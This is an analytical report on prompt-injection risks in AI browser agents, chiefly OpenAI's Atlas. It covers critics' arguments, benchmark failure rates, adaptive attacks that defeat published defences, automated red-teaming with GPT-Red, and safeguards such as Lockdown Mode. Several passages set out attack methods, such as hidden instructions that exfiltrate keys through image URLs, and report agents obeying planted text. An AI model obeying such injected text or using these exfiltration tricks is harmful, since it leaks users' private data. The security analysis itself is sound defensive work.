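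OpenAI's advice to users was also typical, though less specific than Anthropic's. Stuckey recommended logged-in mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, but users have to decide which sites qualify. Anthropic told its testers to avoid sites with financial, legal, medical or other sensitive information. That is easier to follow, but it rules out much of what someone might want an assistant to do, and an ordinary mailbox may contain all of those kinds of information.

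## Critics' view that browser agents were released too early

Simon Willison objected to browser agents as a category, including those from OpenAI's rivals, which were taking much the same risk. On 25 August 2025, two months before Atlas, he wrote that he expected the concept of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. *8 posts tagged “browser-agents”* includes this post and his reaction the next day to Anthropic's pilot. He thought Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen, but he called its 11.2% attack success rate "catastrophic" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such agents without completely reliable protection could be a good idea.

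### Why 99% is a failing grade

Willison holds that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker looks for the one input in a hundred that works and then uses it again. People happily use dictation software that gets one word in a hundred wrong, but those errors are accidents and most do little harm.

Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help the defender. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts was much lower than the formula would predict from the single-attempt success rate. The formula also doesn't account for attackers, who can learn from each failure.

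Willison thought guardrails were not a credible solution against the determined adversaries Stuckey had warned about. He worried that OpenAI's talk of "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, would create a false sense of security.

### Asking users to judge the risk

Willison's other main complaint was that OpenAI left security decisions to its users, which he called "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". He also could not get Watch Mode to turn on when he tested it.

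Stuckey's advice to use logged-in mode only on very trusted sites is harder to follow than it looks, because a trusted site can contain text written by strangers. Brave's attack on Comet began with a Reddit comment, and OpenAI's own examples begin with an email, which may come from someone the user doesn't trust even if they trust Gmail.

An experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026 supports Willison on this point. In it, 1,053 paid developers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, according to Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own data, but developers should be better than most at recognising a dangerous command.

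The same experiment also counts against Willison's distrust of protections that rely on AI, since Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison accepted that the check was better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out that it would still have missed 11%.

### Schneier's claim that no agent is secure

In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, Bruce Schneier (2025), a well-known writer on computer security, reached a similar conclusion from an attack on ChatGPT by the security researcher Michael Bargury. The attacker shares a document with the victim through Google Drive that looks like a company policy on meetings but also contains 300 words of instructions in tiny white type. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise a meeting, it follows the hidden instructions to search the Drive for API keys, which are passwords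 that programs use, and add them to the web address of an image. Loading the image sends the keys to the attacker.

Schneier wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems" secure against such attacks, and that everybody should "stop and really think" before deploying any. He also thought most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist. That accusation no longer fitted OpenAI after Stuckey's post, which acknowledged that the problem was unsolved. But the post made the rest of Schneier's case harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had released the agent despite agreeing with him on this point.

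Schneier has varied his wording on whether prompt injection can be solved. On the day of the Atlas launch, Willison (2025) quoted an essay in which Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". In their January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, they called it "an unsolvable problem" that gets worse when AIs have tools, but a few sentences later wrote that they didn't know whether anyone could build a language model immune to it. The more cautious wording is better supported, since nobody has proved that such a model is impossible.

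In the same essay they suggested that an agent can have only two of the qualities fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through restaurant they would choose fast and secure, training the agent only on food orders and having it pass anything else to a manager. Atlas's agent was supposed to handle almost any website, so OpenAI couldn't narrow it this way without giving up much of the product.

George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that the new flaws were "significantly more dangerous" than those of older browsers because the AI reads content and makes decisions for the user, whereas an attack on a normal browser required the user to take several actions. This slightly understates the risk of older browsers, since a malicious page could infect some of them just by loading.

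### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts, analysts at the technology research and advisory firm Gartner, wrote that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reported that they thought organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to block the browsers for longer.

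Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons for its advice. The analysts also worried that agents would make mistakes of their own, such as booking the wrong flights, and that browsers would send confidential data to AI companies' servers. They expected some employees to have the browser complete their security training. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would therefore not have satisfied Gartner, so its advice is weaker evidence about prompt injection than the headlines suggest.

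The advice was also for businesses. In an article titled *Gartner*, the technology site Thurrott said individuals should take it seriously too, but noted that Gartner's definition would cover Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows. It also reported Gartner's view that understanding the risks would take "years, not months."

Several people in the security industry doubted that a ban would work. Javvad Malik of KnowBe4, which sells security training, told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans are rarely sustainable and that companies should assess the AI services behind each browser. Gartner had also suggested such assessments, but Akhil Verghese of the AI consultancy Krazimo told TechNewsWorld they weren't practical because AI browser makers reveal so little about how they process data. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a ban futile because the technology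 had already spread throughout companies. These are good objections to a ban, but they don't show that the browsers were safe to release. If companies can't keep a risky product out, its maker has more reason to be careful before releasing it.

### Whether the value justified the risk

Charlie Eriksen of Aikido argued against release more cautiously than Willison or Gartner. He told Nolan that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not change "the underlying dynamic". Until agents had much clearer limits on what they could do and whose instructions they followed, he thought it reasonable to doubt that "the tradeoff makes sense for everyday users right now".

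Others objected to OpenAI promoting the product despite the flaw. Quartz quoted Stuckey's admission and added, "The company launched Atlas anyway." A University of Sydney commentary quoted Altman's description of Atlas as a "once-a-decade opportunity" to rethink how people browse, then contrasted the security risks with "glossy marketing".

Together, these criticisms make roughly the following argument:

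1. A stranger's text can make an agent do serious harm in a user's signed-in accounts.
2. OpenAI could not reliably prevent this when it released Atlas, and knew it.
3. Ordinary users cannot make up for this by choosing safe sites or watching the agent.
4. For ordinary users, the agent's value does not justify the remaining risk.
5. A company should not release and promote a product to people for whom the risk outweighs the value.

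Therefore, OpenAI should not have released an agent with access to signed-in accounts to ordinary users in October 2025.

OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the danger and said it could not stop every attack. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about users. Few people would defend selling a product that does its buyers more harm than good, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the agent was worth the risk.

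Whether browser agents were released too early depends on how often users come to harm, how bad the harm is and how much they gain from the agent. Willison's 99% argument doesn't settle the question, because people use email and online banking even though they know some attacks succeed.

At launch, critics had good reason to think people gained little from browser agents, which made even a small risk hard to justify. Willison compared agent mode to watching a first-time computer user learn to use a mouse, and hadn't found a use for it. Thurrott thought no AI browser automated tasks well.

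Willison's own experience soon made this less clear. On 22 December 2025, the day OpenAI published its forecast, he reported his first success with a browser agent. He couldn't remember how he had set up a feature of his website, so he signed in to the internet services company Cloudflare and asked Claude's Chrome extension to find the setting, which took one minute and 45 seconds. He called this "a very positive experience", though he remained deeply sceptical of browser agents and had watched this one "like a hawk". In February 2026 he used the extension again, to add labels to a chart, and was impressed.

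Willison, however, is an unusual user who understood the attack, chose a narrow task and paid attention throughout, much as Stuckey had recommended. Someone who asks an agent to deal with a full inbox while they make dinner takes a much bigger risk. Some people may also gain more from an agent than Willison did. He noted that Atlas's agent relies on the same page labels as screen readers for blind people, and a person who finds ordinary websites difficult might reasonably accept more risk for an agent that can use them.

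Since OpenAI published no failure rate for Atlas at launch, nobody outside the company could properly compare the risk with the benefit. Whether the release was too early therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI had to show that Atlas was safe enough or critics had to show that it wasn't. Willison would not trust any of these products until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". If that is the right standard for a product with access to someone's email, OpenAI released Atlas too early even if the risk later turned out to be small.

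### Replies to the critics

One reply is that OpenAI told users about the danger and let them choose. Agent mode was a preview for paying customers, who could use logged-out mode or avoid the agent. This is a fair answer to any charge that OpenAI hid the problem, but a less convincing defence of the release, because a warning without a failure rate doesn't tell users how much risk they are accepting. The choice also affects people who didn't make it, such as a friend whose medical news is in an email the agent can read.

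A second reply is that real use reveals attacks that laboratories miss, and even Willison liked OpenAI's plan to watch for them. But OpenAI's December post suggests that laboratories can also find attacks first. According to Nolan, the company wrote that its automated attacker had found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming nor "external reports".

Companies can also learn from real attackers without putting customers' accounts at risk. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, described a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited strangers to email a test assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. They made about 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. A contest like this can't reproduce everything people do with a browser, but it shows companies had options between private testing and general release.

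A third reply is that few criminals were using the technique, as OpenAI said in November 2025. Willison agreed for some time, telling the podcast Screaming in the Cloud that he hadn't yet seen such attacks exploited in the wild. He thought this was because people weren't using the products much. If he was right, the reply gets weaker as the products gain users and become more attractive targets.

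In an essay that Willison discussed in December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned that AI companies were making a mistake by treating the absence of successful attacks as evidence of good security. He called this "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation breaks a safety rule, gets away with it and gradually comes to treat the breach as normal. Many people partly blame this habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The absence of successful attacks is some evidence of security, but it reflects what attackers have tried more than what would work.

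### What the critics thought in 2026

Schneier began to write more about limiting attacks after they start. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) described prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack and argued that this gives defenders a set of countermeasures. This view is more hopeful than Schneier's August 2025 statement that nobody knew how to defend against these attacks, but it is compatible with it, because a defender can stop a theft without stopping the injection.

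Other researchers were still critical of the browsers that summer. Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reported that researchers had tested seven browsers and found four vulnerable to attacks that trick the agent into handing over personal data. Live Science reported the researchers' verdict under the headline *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*. The result is good evidence that the flaw remained, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users would be harmed.

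In June, Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on an AI's judgement, but he added that its existence implied ChatGPT's default settings did not give robust protection against determined attackers. Later that month, after Irarrázaval's challenge, he changed his mind about how hard the attacks were, writing that AI companies' training did appear to make them "much harder to pull off". He still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

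This caution is reasonable because attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and a more skilled attacker might succeed on the first try. If the 6,000 attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 2,000 attacks would work.

In August, Anthropic reported that all 720 prompt injection attempts in an outside company's test of Claude Code had failed. Willison had predicted a Challenger-like disaster for coding agents in 2026. He wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong and would "love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem for Claude Code users, but he wanted more independent confirmation.

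Later that month, Willison reported an attack on Claude Code that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. The attack tricked the agent into downloading an archive and running code that loaded a malicious file from the archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the automatic safety check blocked the clean-up. Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. The attack therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's result, but it shows that an agent can resist injected instructions and still be unsafe.

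In August, Willison's preferred solution was to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Atlas's logged-out mode came close to this, and he called it "very smart" the day after the launch. He objected to offering logged-in mode to people who couldn't judge when it was safe.

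## How often attacks still succeed

OpenAI's case for releasing agents depends on successful attacks becoming rare enough to tolerate, and in October 2025 they were not rare. Within about a day of the Atlas launch, security researchers showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change how the browser behaved. These demonstrations did little harm. Like Brave's attacks on Comet, they showed that an attack could work but didn't measure how often attacks succeed.

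*The Attacker Moves Second*, a study from the same month by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Its 14 authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to each defence, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

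### Twelve defences that failed

Some of the defences only change the prompt. One marks the text that the model should trust, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Training a model on examples of attacks worked no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters, which are separate models that scan text for injections. The adaptive attacks bypassed three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

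The last two defences rely on a secret. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent tries to take the same actions, they probably came from planted text, so MELON raises an alarm. Attacks got past it 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about how it worked, and 95% when the attacker had read the paper describing it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human attackers. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

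The researchers gave their attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so these figures don't measure an ordinary criminal's chance of success. They thought filters were still worth having against unsophisticated attackers. They didn't test Atlas, or any design like CaMeL that limits what a model can do after an injection succeeds. But the kinds of defence they broke include the ones Stuckey listed for Atlas, namely training and systems that detect attacks, and they found that stacking several filters didn't solve the problem.

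### GPT-Red

The study also suggested that training models against attacks that keep improving might work better. In earlier research on image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks had failed in the same way. Models became meaningfully harder to fool only when the attacks improved during training, and only against the kinds of attack used.

OpenAI's GPT-Red, introduced in July 2026, comes much closer to that method. OpenAI trained the attacker together with a varied group of defending models. Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the second requirement, the defenders could have earned the reward by refusing to do anything. As the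 defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar situations by copying the scenarios from a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Gray Swan ran the contest and wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. GPT-Red and human testers separately attacked GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released a few weeks after Atlas. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans.

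OpenAI did thousands of hours of red-teaming before launching Atlas. If its human testers were like the ones in this comparison, they probably missed most of the attacks that a stronger attacker would have found. People had beaten the software in Nasr and colleagues' contest only nine months earlier, but that was a different test with different software.

GPT-Red also worked outside a simulation, against Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals: getting Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

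OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The largest model in that family, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reported that the model's ordinary abilities hadn't suffered and that it wasn't simply refusing more requests.

The 0.05% is an average, though, and an attacker can choose a type of attack that works better than average. In the same post, OpenAI described one type of direct attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now worked less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. That's a big improvement, but someone who knew about this attack might still succeed far more often than 0.05% of the time.

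### Direct and indirect attacks

The 0.05% figure also has little bearing on browsing, because it covers only direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's or OpenAI's instructions. In attacks on browser agents, the user is usually the victim.

OpenAI wrote in July that its newest model scored above 97% on several tests of indirect attacks involving web browsing and developer tools. In August it added figures for a harder set. TechRepublic reported that these attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest. Sol therefore failed about 75 times as often against these indirect attacks as against direct ones.

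By 2026, attacks succeeded much less often than a year earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares several generations of models on two collections of known indirect attacks. On the first, which targets connected apps, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them. On the second, which uses stronger attacks on search and other tools, resistance rose from 42.3% to 91.0%. If the model in Atlas was about as easy to fool as GPT-5.1, more than half of these stronger attacks would have worked on it at launch, before any extra safeguards.

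Nasr and colleagues had shown that it is easiest to improve against known attacks. These are the two tests that OpenAI dropped in September.

### Astra's results, inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.79% for resistance to indirect attacks on its harder test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% against direct attacks.

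OpenAI used GPT-Red's methods to train Astra and to generate this test, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks. OpenAI reduced this problem in its jailbreak tests by taking half of the attacks from an attacker it had kept out of training. It described no such separation for its prompt injection test, but it also published results from Gray Swan, which used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker's estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Success could mean stealing or destroying data, taking over a system or spending money without permission.

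PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, got similar results. Its *FrontierBreach* test plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include data theft and ransomware. Attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% against Astra. The company has a commercial reason to make agents look unsafe, and it advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other tests. But the test doesn't make every product look bad, since success rates ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5.

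The alignment section of OpenAI's system card reports another test. The model had a browsing task and could reach a message board that contained instructions to do things the user hadn't asked for, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate. Still, the result shows that a third party's text can make an agent misbehave even when its model resisted 96% of the attacks in OpenAI's main test.

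| Test | What the figure counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, direct attacks | Successful attempts | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI, indirect attacks | Successful attempts | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, published by OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| PromptArmor, office tasks | Successful test cases | 33.3% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI, message board | Runs in which the model obeyed | 52% | 0% |

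Astra improved on its predecessor in all five tests, which is strong evidence that the progress is real, but the size of the improvement varied. Failures fell eighteenfold on OpenAI's own indirect test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's and fourfold on PromptArmor's. One would expect this gap if training against GPT-Red protects better against attacks like GPT-Red's than against those that other people invent.

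Astra also isn't the model most people use. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6 Sol the standard ChatGPT model for paying customers and GPT-6 Luna the standard for free users and those on the cheapest plan. In the prompt injection results from OpenAI's system card update *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80%, according to the Chinese journalist 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. That means 2.87% of attacks succeeded against Sol and 4.20% against Luna, roughly 14 and 20 times Astra's rate. Luna's rate was also higher than the 2.94% OpenAI reported for the previous Luna in August, though OpenAI may have changed the test since then.

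Newer models don't always resist attacks better, even when they improve in other ways. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, found the new models less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Jailbreaks are a different threat from prompt injection, so this doesn't show that the new models are easier to hijack through a web page.

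The same system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. That could make any test result less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with a real mailbox. The October update, as 鲍 reported, also mentions that models sometimes mistook an ordinary obstacle in a test for a prompt injection attack.

### Tests of whole browsers

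Most of these results come from tests of models alone. A browser agent also has filters, confirmation requests and limits on what it can do, each of which could stop an attack that works on the model. A browser can also have weaknesses that a test of the model wouldn't reveal.

In 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers as whole products and found four vulnerable. Their result is better evidence about the software people used than a model's score is, but it counts vulnerable browsers, not successful attempts. A single round of tests also can't show whether browsers were improving.

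### What repeated attempts add up to

A low failure rate protects users less if attackers can keep trying. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At the 0.05% success rate that OpenAI reported for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 3%, which is close to GPT-6 Sol's rate for indirect attacks, an attacker needs 23 attempts for a chance of about 50%. At Astra's 0.21%, the same chance takes about 330 attempts, which would hinder someone typing attacks by hand but hardly a professional spammer.

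Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack has an average success rate of 3% across 100 scenarios. If every attempt in every scenario has a 3% chance, 23 attempts at each will break about half of the scenarios. But the average is also 3% if the attack always works in three scenarios and never works in the other 97. In that case, the first attempt at each scenario breaks those three, and further attempts break no more.

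Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer without extra safeguards, the attacker's chance of success rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach that level. The difference is presumably because some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

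Attackers who learn from their failures can also do better than the formula predicts. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on the 12 defences show how much better they can do.

It's better to measure the effect of repeated attempts than to calculate it from a single rate. When VentureBeat compared companies' disclosures in February 2026, it noted that OpenAI's system card had no figures for repeated attempts. It pointed to an outside test by Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over longer conversations. By September, OpenAI was publishing Gray Swan's results for one, 10 and 15 attempts, though a determined attacker could make many more than 15.

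### Why a test result is not a rate of harm

TechRepublic cautioned that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a real breach. Every test run contains an attack, but most web pages and emails don't, so a user's risk depends heavily on how often their agent encounters one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent reads 10,000 pages and messages a year for each user, and that one in 100,000 contains a competent attack. Each user would then encounter an attack about once in ten years. If 0.21% of attacks succeed, the user's yearly risk is about one in 4,800, which many people would accept for a useful assistant. Across 100 million users, though, there would be 21,000 successful attacks a year, or 377,000 if 3.77% of attacks succeed.

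If criminals became more interested and attacks became 20 times as common, users would be slightly worse off than they were before the eighteenfold improvement that OpenAI measured between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The calculation doesn't apply to someone an attacker has singled out, because that person's inbox may receive a dozen attacks in a week.

Tests also count very different events as successes. In one of the tests Nasr and colleagues used, an attack succeeded if the model printed a word the attacker had chosen. In PromptArmor's test, success could mean that ransomware had locked a company's files. In a real product, the user might still refuse to confirm the final step, or OpenAI's monitors might notice the attack and block it for everyone else.

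### Attacks outside the laboratory

No company has published a count of real victims, which would be the best evidence about harm. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale. By March 2026, it was saying that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, which implies that it had seen real attacks. But its example, the fake email about a restructuring, came from researchers.

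At least one attack had caused trouble by then. In February 2026, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, that installed another AI agent on the computers of people who downloaded it. Willison linked this to a weakness that the researcher Adnan Khan had already reported to Cline. The weakness let a stranger hijack the AI that sorted Cline's bug reports and then gain the ability to publish new versions of the tool. The unauthorised version did nothing worse than install the agent, but it could have done much more harm.

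Fooling a single agent, Cline's bug sorter, was enough to reach everyone who downloaded Cline's tool. A failure rate averaged over many separate attempts doesn't account for how many people one successful attack can reach. However, the bug sorter was not a browser agent, and one incident can't show how common such attacks are.

There has been no known wave of attacks on browser agents, which is mildly reassuring. If criminals had been stealing email through Atlas on a large scale, some victims would probably have noticed and complained, but smaller thefts could easily have gone unnoticed. Atlas also closed after less than ten months, so criminals had little time to build a business around it.

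## Whether OpenAI's product decisions matched its statements

Releasing Atlas did not contradict OpenAI's statements, because the company never promised to hold back agents until prompt injection was solved. But it said on launch day that its safeguards would not stop every attack, and by March 2026 it was advising other developers to build systems that limit the damage when one succeeds. It is fair to apply that advice to OpenAI's own products and judge each decision by whether it limits what a successful attacker can steal or break, rather than relying on the attack failing or the user noticing it in time.

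### The settings Atlas launched with

Logged-out mode meets the standard because it keeps a hijacked agent out of the user's accounts. OpenAI made it optional, although it could probably have made it the default. A user buying groceries could then have approved access to only the shop's site. The extra approvals would have annoyed some users.

OpenAI let the agent work in the user's browser "using the same space, context, and data", as it wrote in a December post. In the same post, it wrote that a more helpful agent also becomes a "higher-value target".

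The confirmation requests were a limited safeguard. OpenAI wrote in the launch-day entry of its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes that ChatGPT "is trained to ask before taking many important actions". The request therefore depends on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool, and "many" leaves some important actions out. In OpenAI's December example, the agent resigned on its user's behalf by email, an action that should have prompted a confirmation. Either the agent didn't ask, or OpenAI left that step out of its demonstration.

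The remaining safeguard was the user's own attention. In the launch post, OpenAI told users to monitor what the agent did, and Willison wrote at launch that the main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch it carefully "at all times". At the livestream the same day, Altman said of agent mode, "You can watch it or you don't have to", according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). The demonstration included a red "stop" button and a "take control" button, which help only someone looking at the screen. Altman was describing a convenience, and an agent that needs constant watching doesn't save much time. Still, a customer who saw the livestream and skipped the post would have heard nearly the opposite of OpenAI's safety advice.

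### Watch Mode and the missing reply

Watch Mode was meant to enforce some of that attention. Stuckey said it would alert users when the agent was working on a sensitive site and pause the agent if they switched to another tab.

The day after the launch, Willison tested Watch Mode on the code-hosting site GitHub and on an online banking site. Neither seemed to trigger it, and Atlas kept navigating even after he switched to another application. He thought the idea was reasonable in theory, comparing it to a driver-assisted car that makes the driver keep their hands on the wheel, but wanted to see it work before counting it as a meaningful protection.

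OpenAI promised the pause only on "specific sensitive sites", so Watch Mode may not have paused on GitHub or Willison's bank because neither was on its list. But OpenAI gave financial institutions as its example, and users had no obvious way to find out which banks it meant. Someone who relied on Watch Mode at an unlisted bank would have felt free to look away, and so would have been less safe than someone who had never heard of it.

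OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to Willison publicly. Its release notes from October 2025 to March 2026 list no fix for Watch Mode. The nearest entry, a week after the launch, mentions "improved reliability when pausing and resuming agent mode", which may or may not be related. In June 2026, OpenAI still promised on its help page that the agent would pause on sensitive sites. On its general safety page, OpenAI lists logged-out mode as a feature of Atlas but Watch Mode as a feature of "ChatGPT agent", the older product, though that could just be loose wording. One person's test on one day can't show that the feature never worked, but OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing the list of sites.

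### How the agent changed while Atlas was running

The December security update, which retrained the agent against newly discovered attacks, followed directly from what OpenAI had said about finding attacks before criminals do. Most other changes to Atlas were unrelated to prompt injection, though a few affected how much an attacker could access.

On 18 December, OpenAI let users create several profiles, each with its own cookies. A careful user could keep one profile for the agent and never sign in to email there, although OpenAI presented the feature as a way to separate work, school and personal browsing. In January it added an option to import cookies and other site data from Chrome, which could give the agent access to accounts the user had never opened in Atlas.

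On 24 February, OpenAI announced that it had reduced the agent's "laziness", so the agent would now persist with tedious tasks such as going through hundreds of emails and extracting the action items. This is in tension with Stuckey's advice at launch, which used "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" as the example of a risky request. Extracting a list is safer than acting on it, because the user sees the list first. But an agent that reads hundreds of emails gives every sender a chance to plant instructions, and by February OpenAI had known for months that some of those instructions would work.

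### Defaults for business customers

OpenAI was more cautious with its largest customers. Administrators on the Enterprise plan had to turn Atlas on for their organisations, while every workspace on the cheaper Business plan had it by default from the start.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told customers not to use Atlas with "regulated, confidential, or production data" and advised them to start with a small group and harmless test data. OpenAI's SOC 2 audit, a common check on how a company protects its customers' data, didn't cover Atlas. Atlas also didn't send records of its activity to the systems companies use to monitor for breaches, so an employer would have struggled to reconstruct what a hijacked agent had done. Administrators couldn't give Atlas a list of permitted websites either.

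This is sound advice for a product with an unsolved security flaw, and it is close to what the security agencies recommended. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to turn Atlas on automatically for Business customers, many of whom presumably never read the page. Consumers got a general warning about the agent but no similar rule about confidential data, even though personal mailboxes contain plenty of it. Some of the caution had little to do with prompt injection, since large companies ask for audits and activity records with any new software.

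### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced on 13 February 2026, fits its admissions better than anything else it released. It is designed to stop data from getting out even if an injection succeeds.

Suppose an attacker sends an email with instructions for ChatGPT to open a web address on the attacker's site that ends in the user's salary. In ordinary browsing, the attacker could read the salary in the site's log of requested addresses, a risk OpenAI had described in January. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. OpenAI has no stored copy for that address, and no request leaves its network, so the salary doesn't reach the attacker's log even if ChatGPT follows the instructions.

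Limiting the agent to stored copies of pages is stricter than OpenAI's usual link check, which lets the agent open addresses that are already public. An attacker might still get a little information past that check by having the agent open one public page for yes and another for no. With stored copies, neither visit reaches the attacker.

In OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, the company lists what else the setting switches off or limits:

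- images from the web, and the display of images in ordinary replies;
- Deep Research, which compiles long reports from many sources;
- agent mode;
- network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace;
- downloading files for analysis, though users can still upload their own.

On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to outside services, and it stops connected apps from making changes that would conflict with its protections.

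Lockdown Mode disabled agent mode entirely, as OpenAI does with a feature when it can't firmly guarantee data safety. OpenAI apparently had no version of agent mode that it could guarantee in this way, which is consistent with what it had written in December. Lockdown Mode therefore did not make browser agents safer to use, and someone worried about the agent in particular could have got the same protection by not using it.

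Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still produce a wrong answer, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents data leaks. Organisations can keep some apps running, which gives data a way to leave. OpenAI advises administrators against letting an app write anything an attacker could see, which presumably includes comments on a document shared with outsiders.

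Lockdown Mode also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That mattered more after July, when OpenAI put Codex and ChatGPT in the same desktop app, because a user who turned on Lockdown Mode there could easily assume it covered everything in the app.

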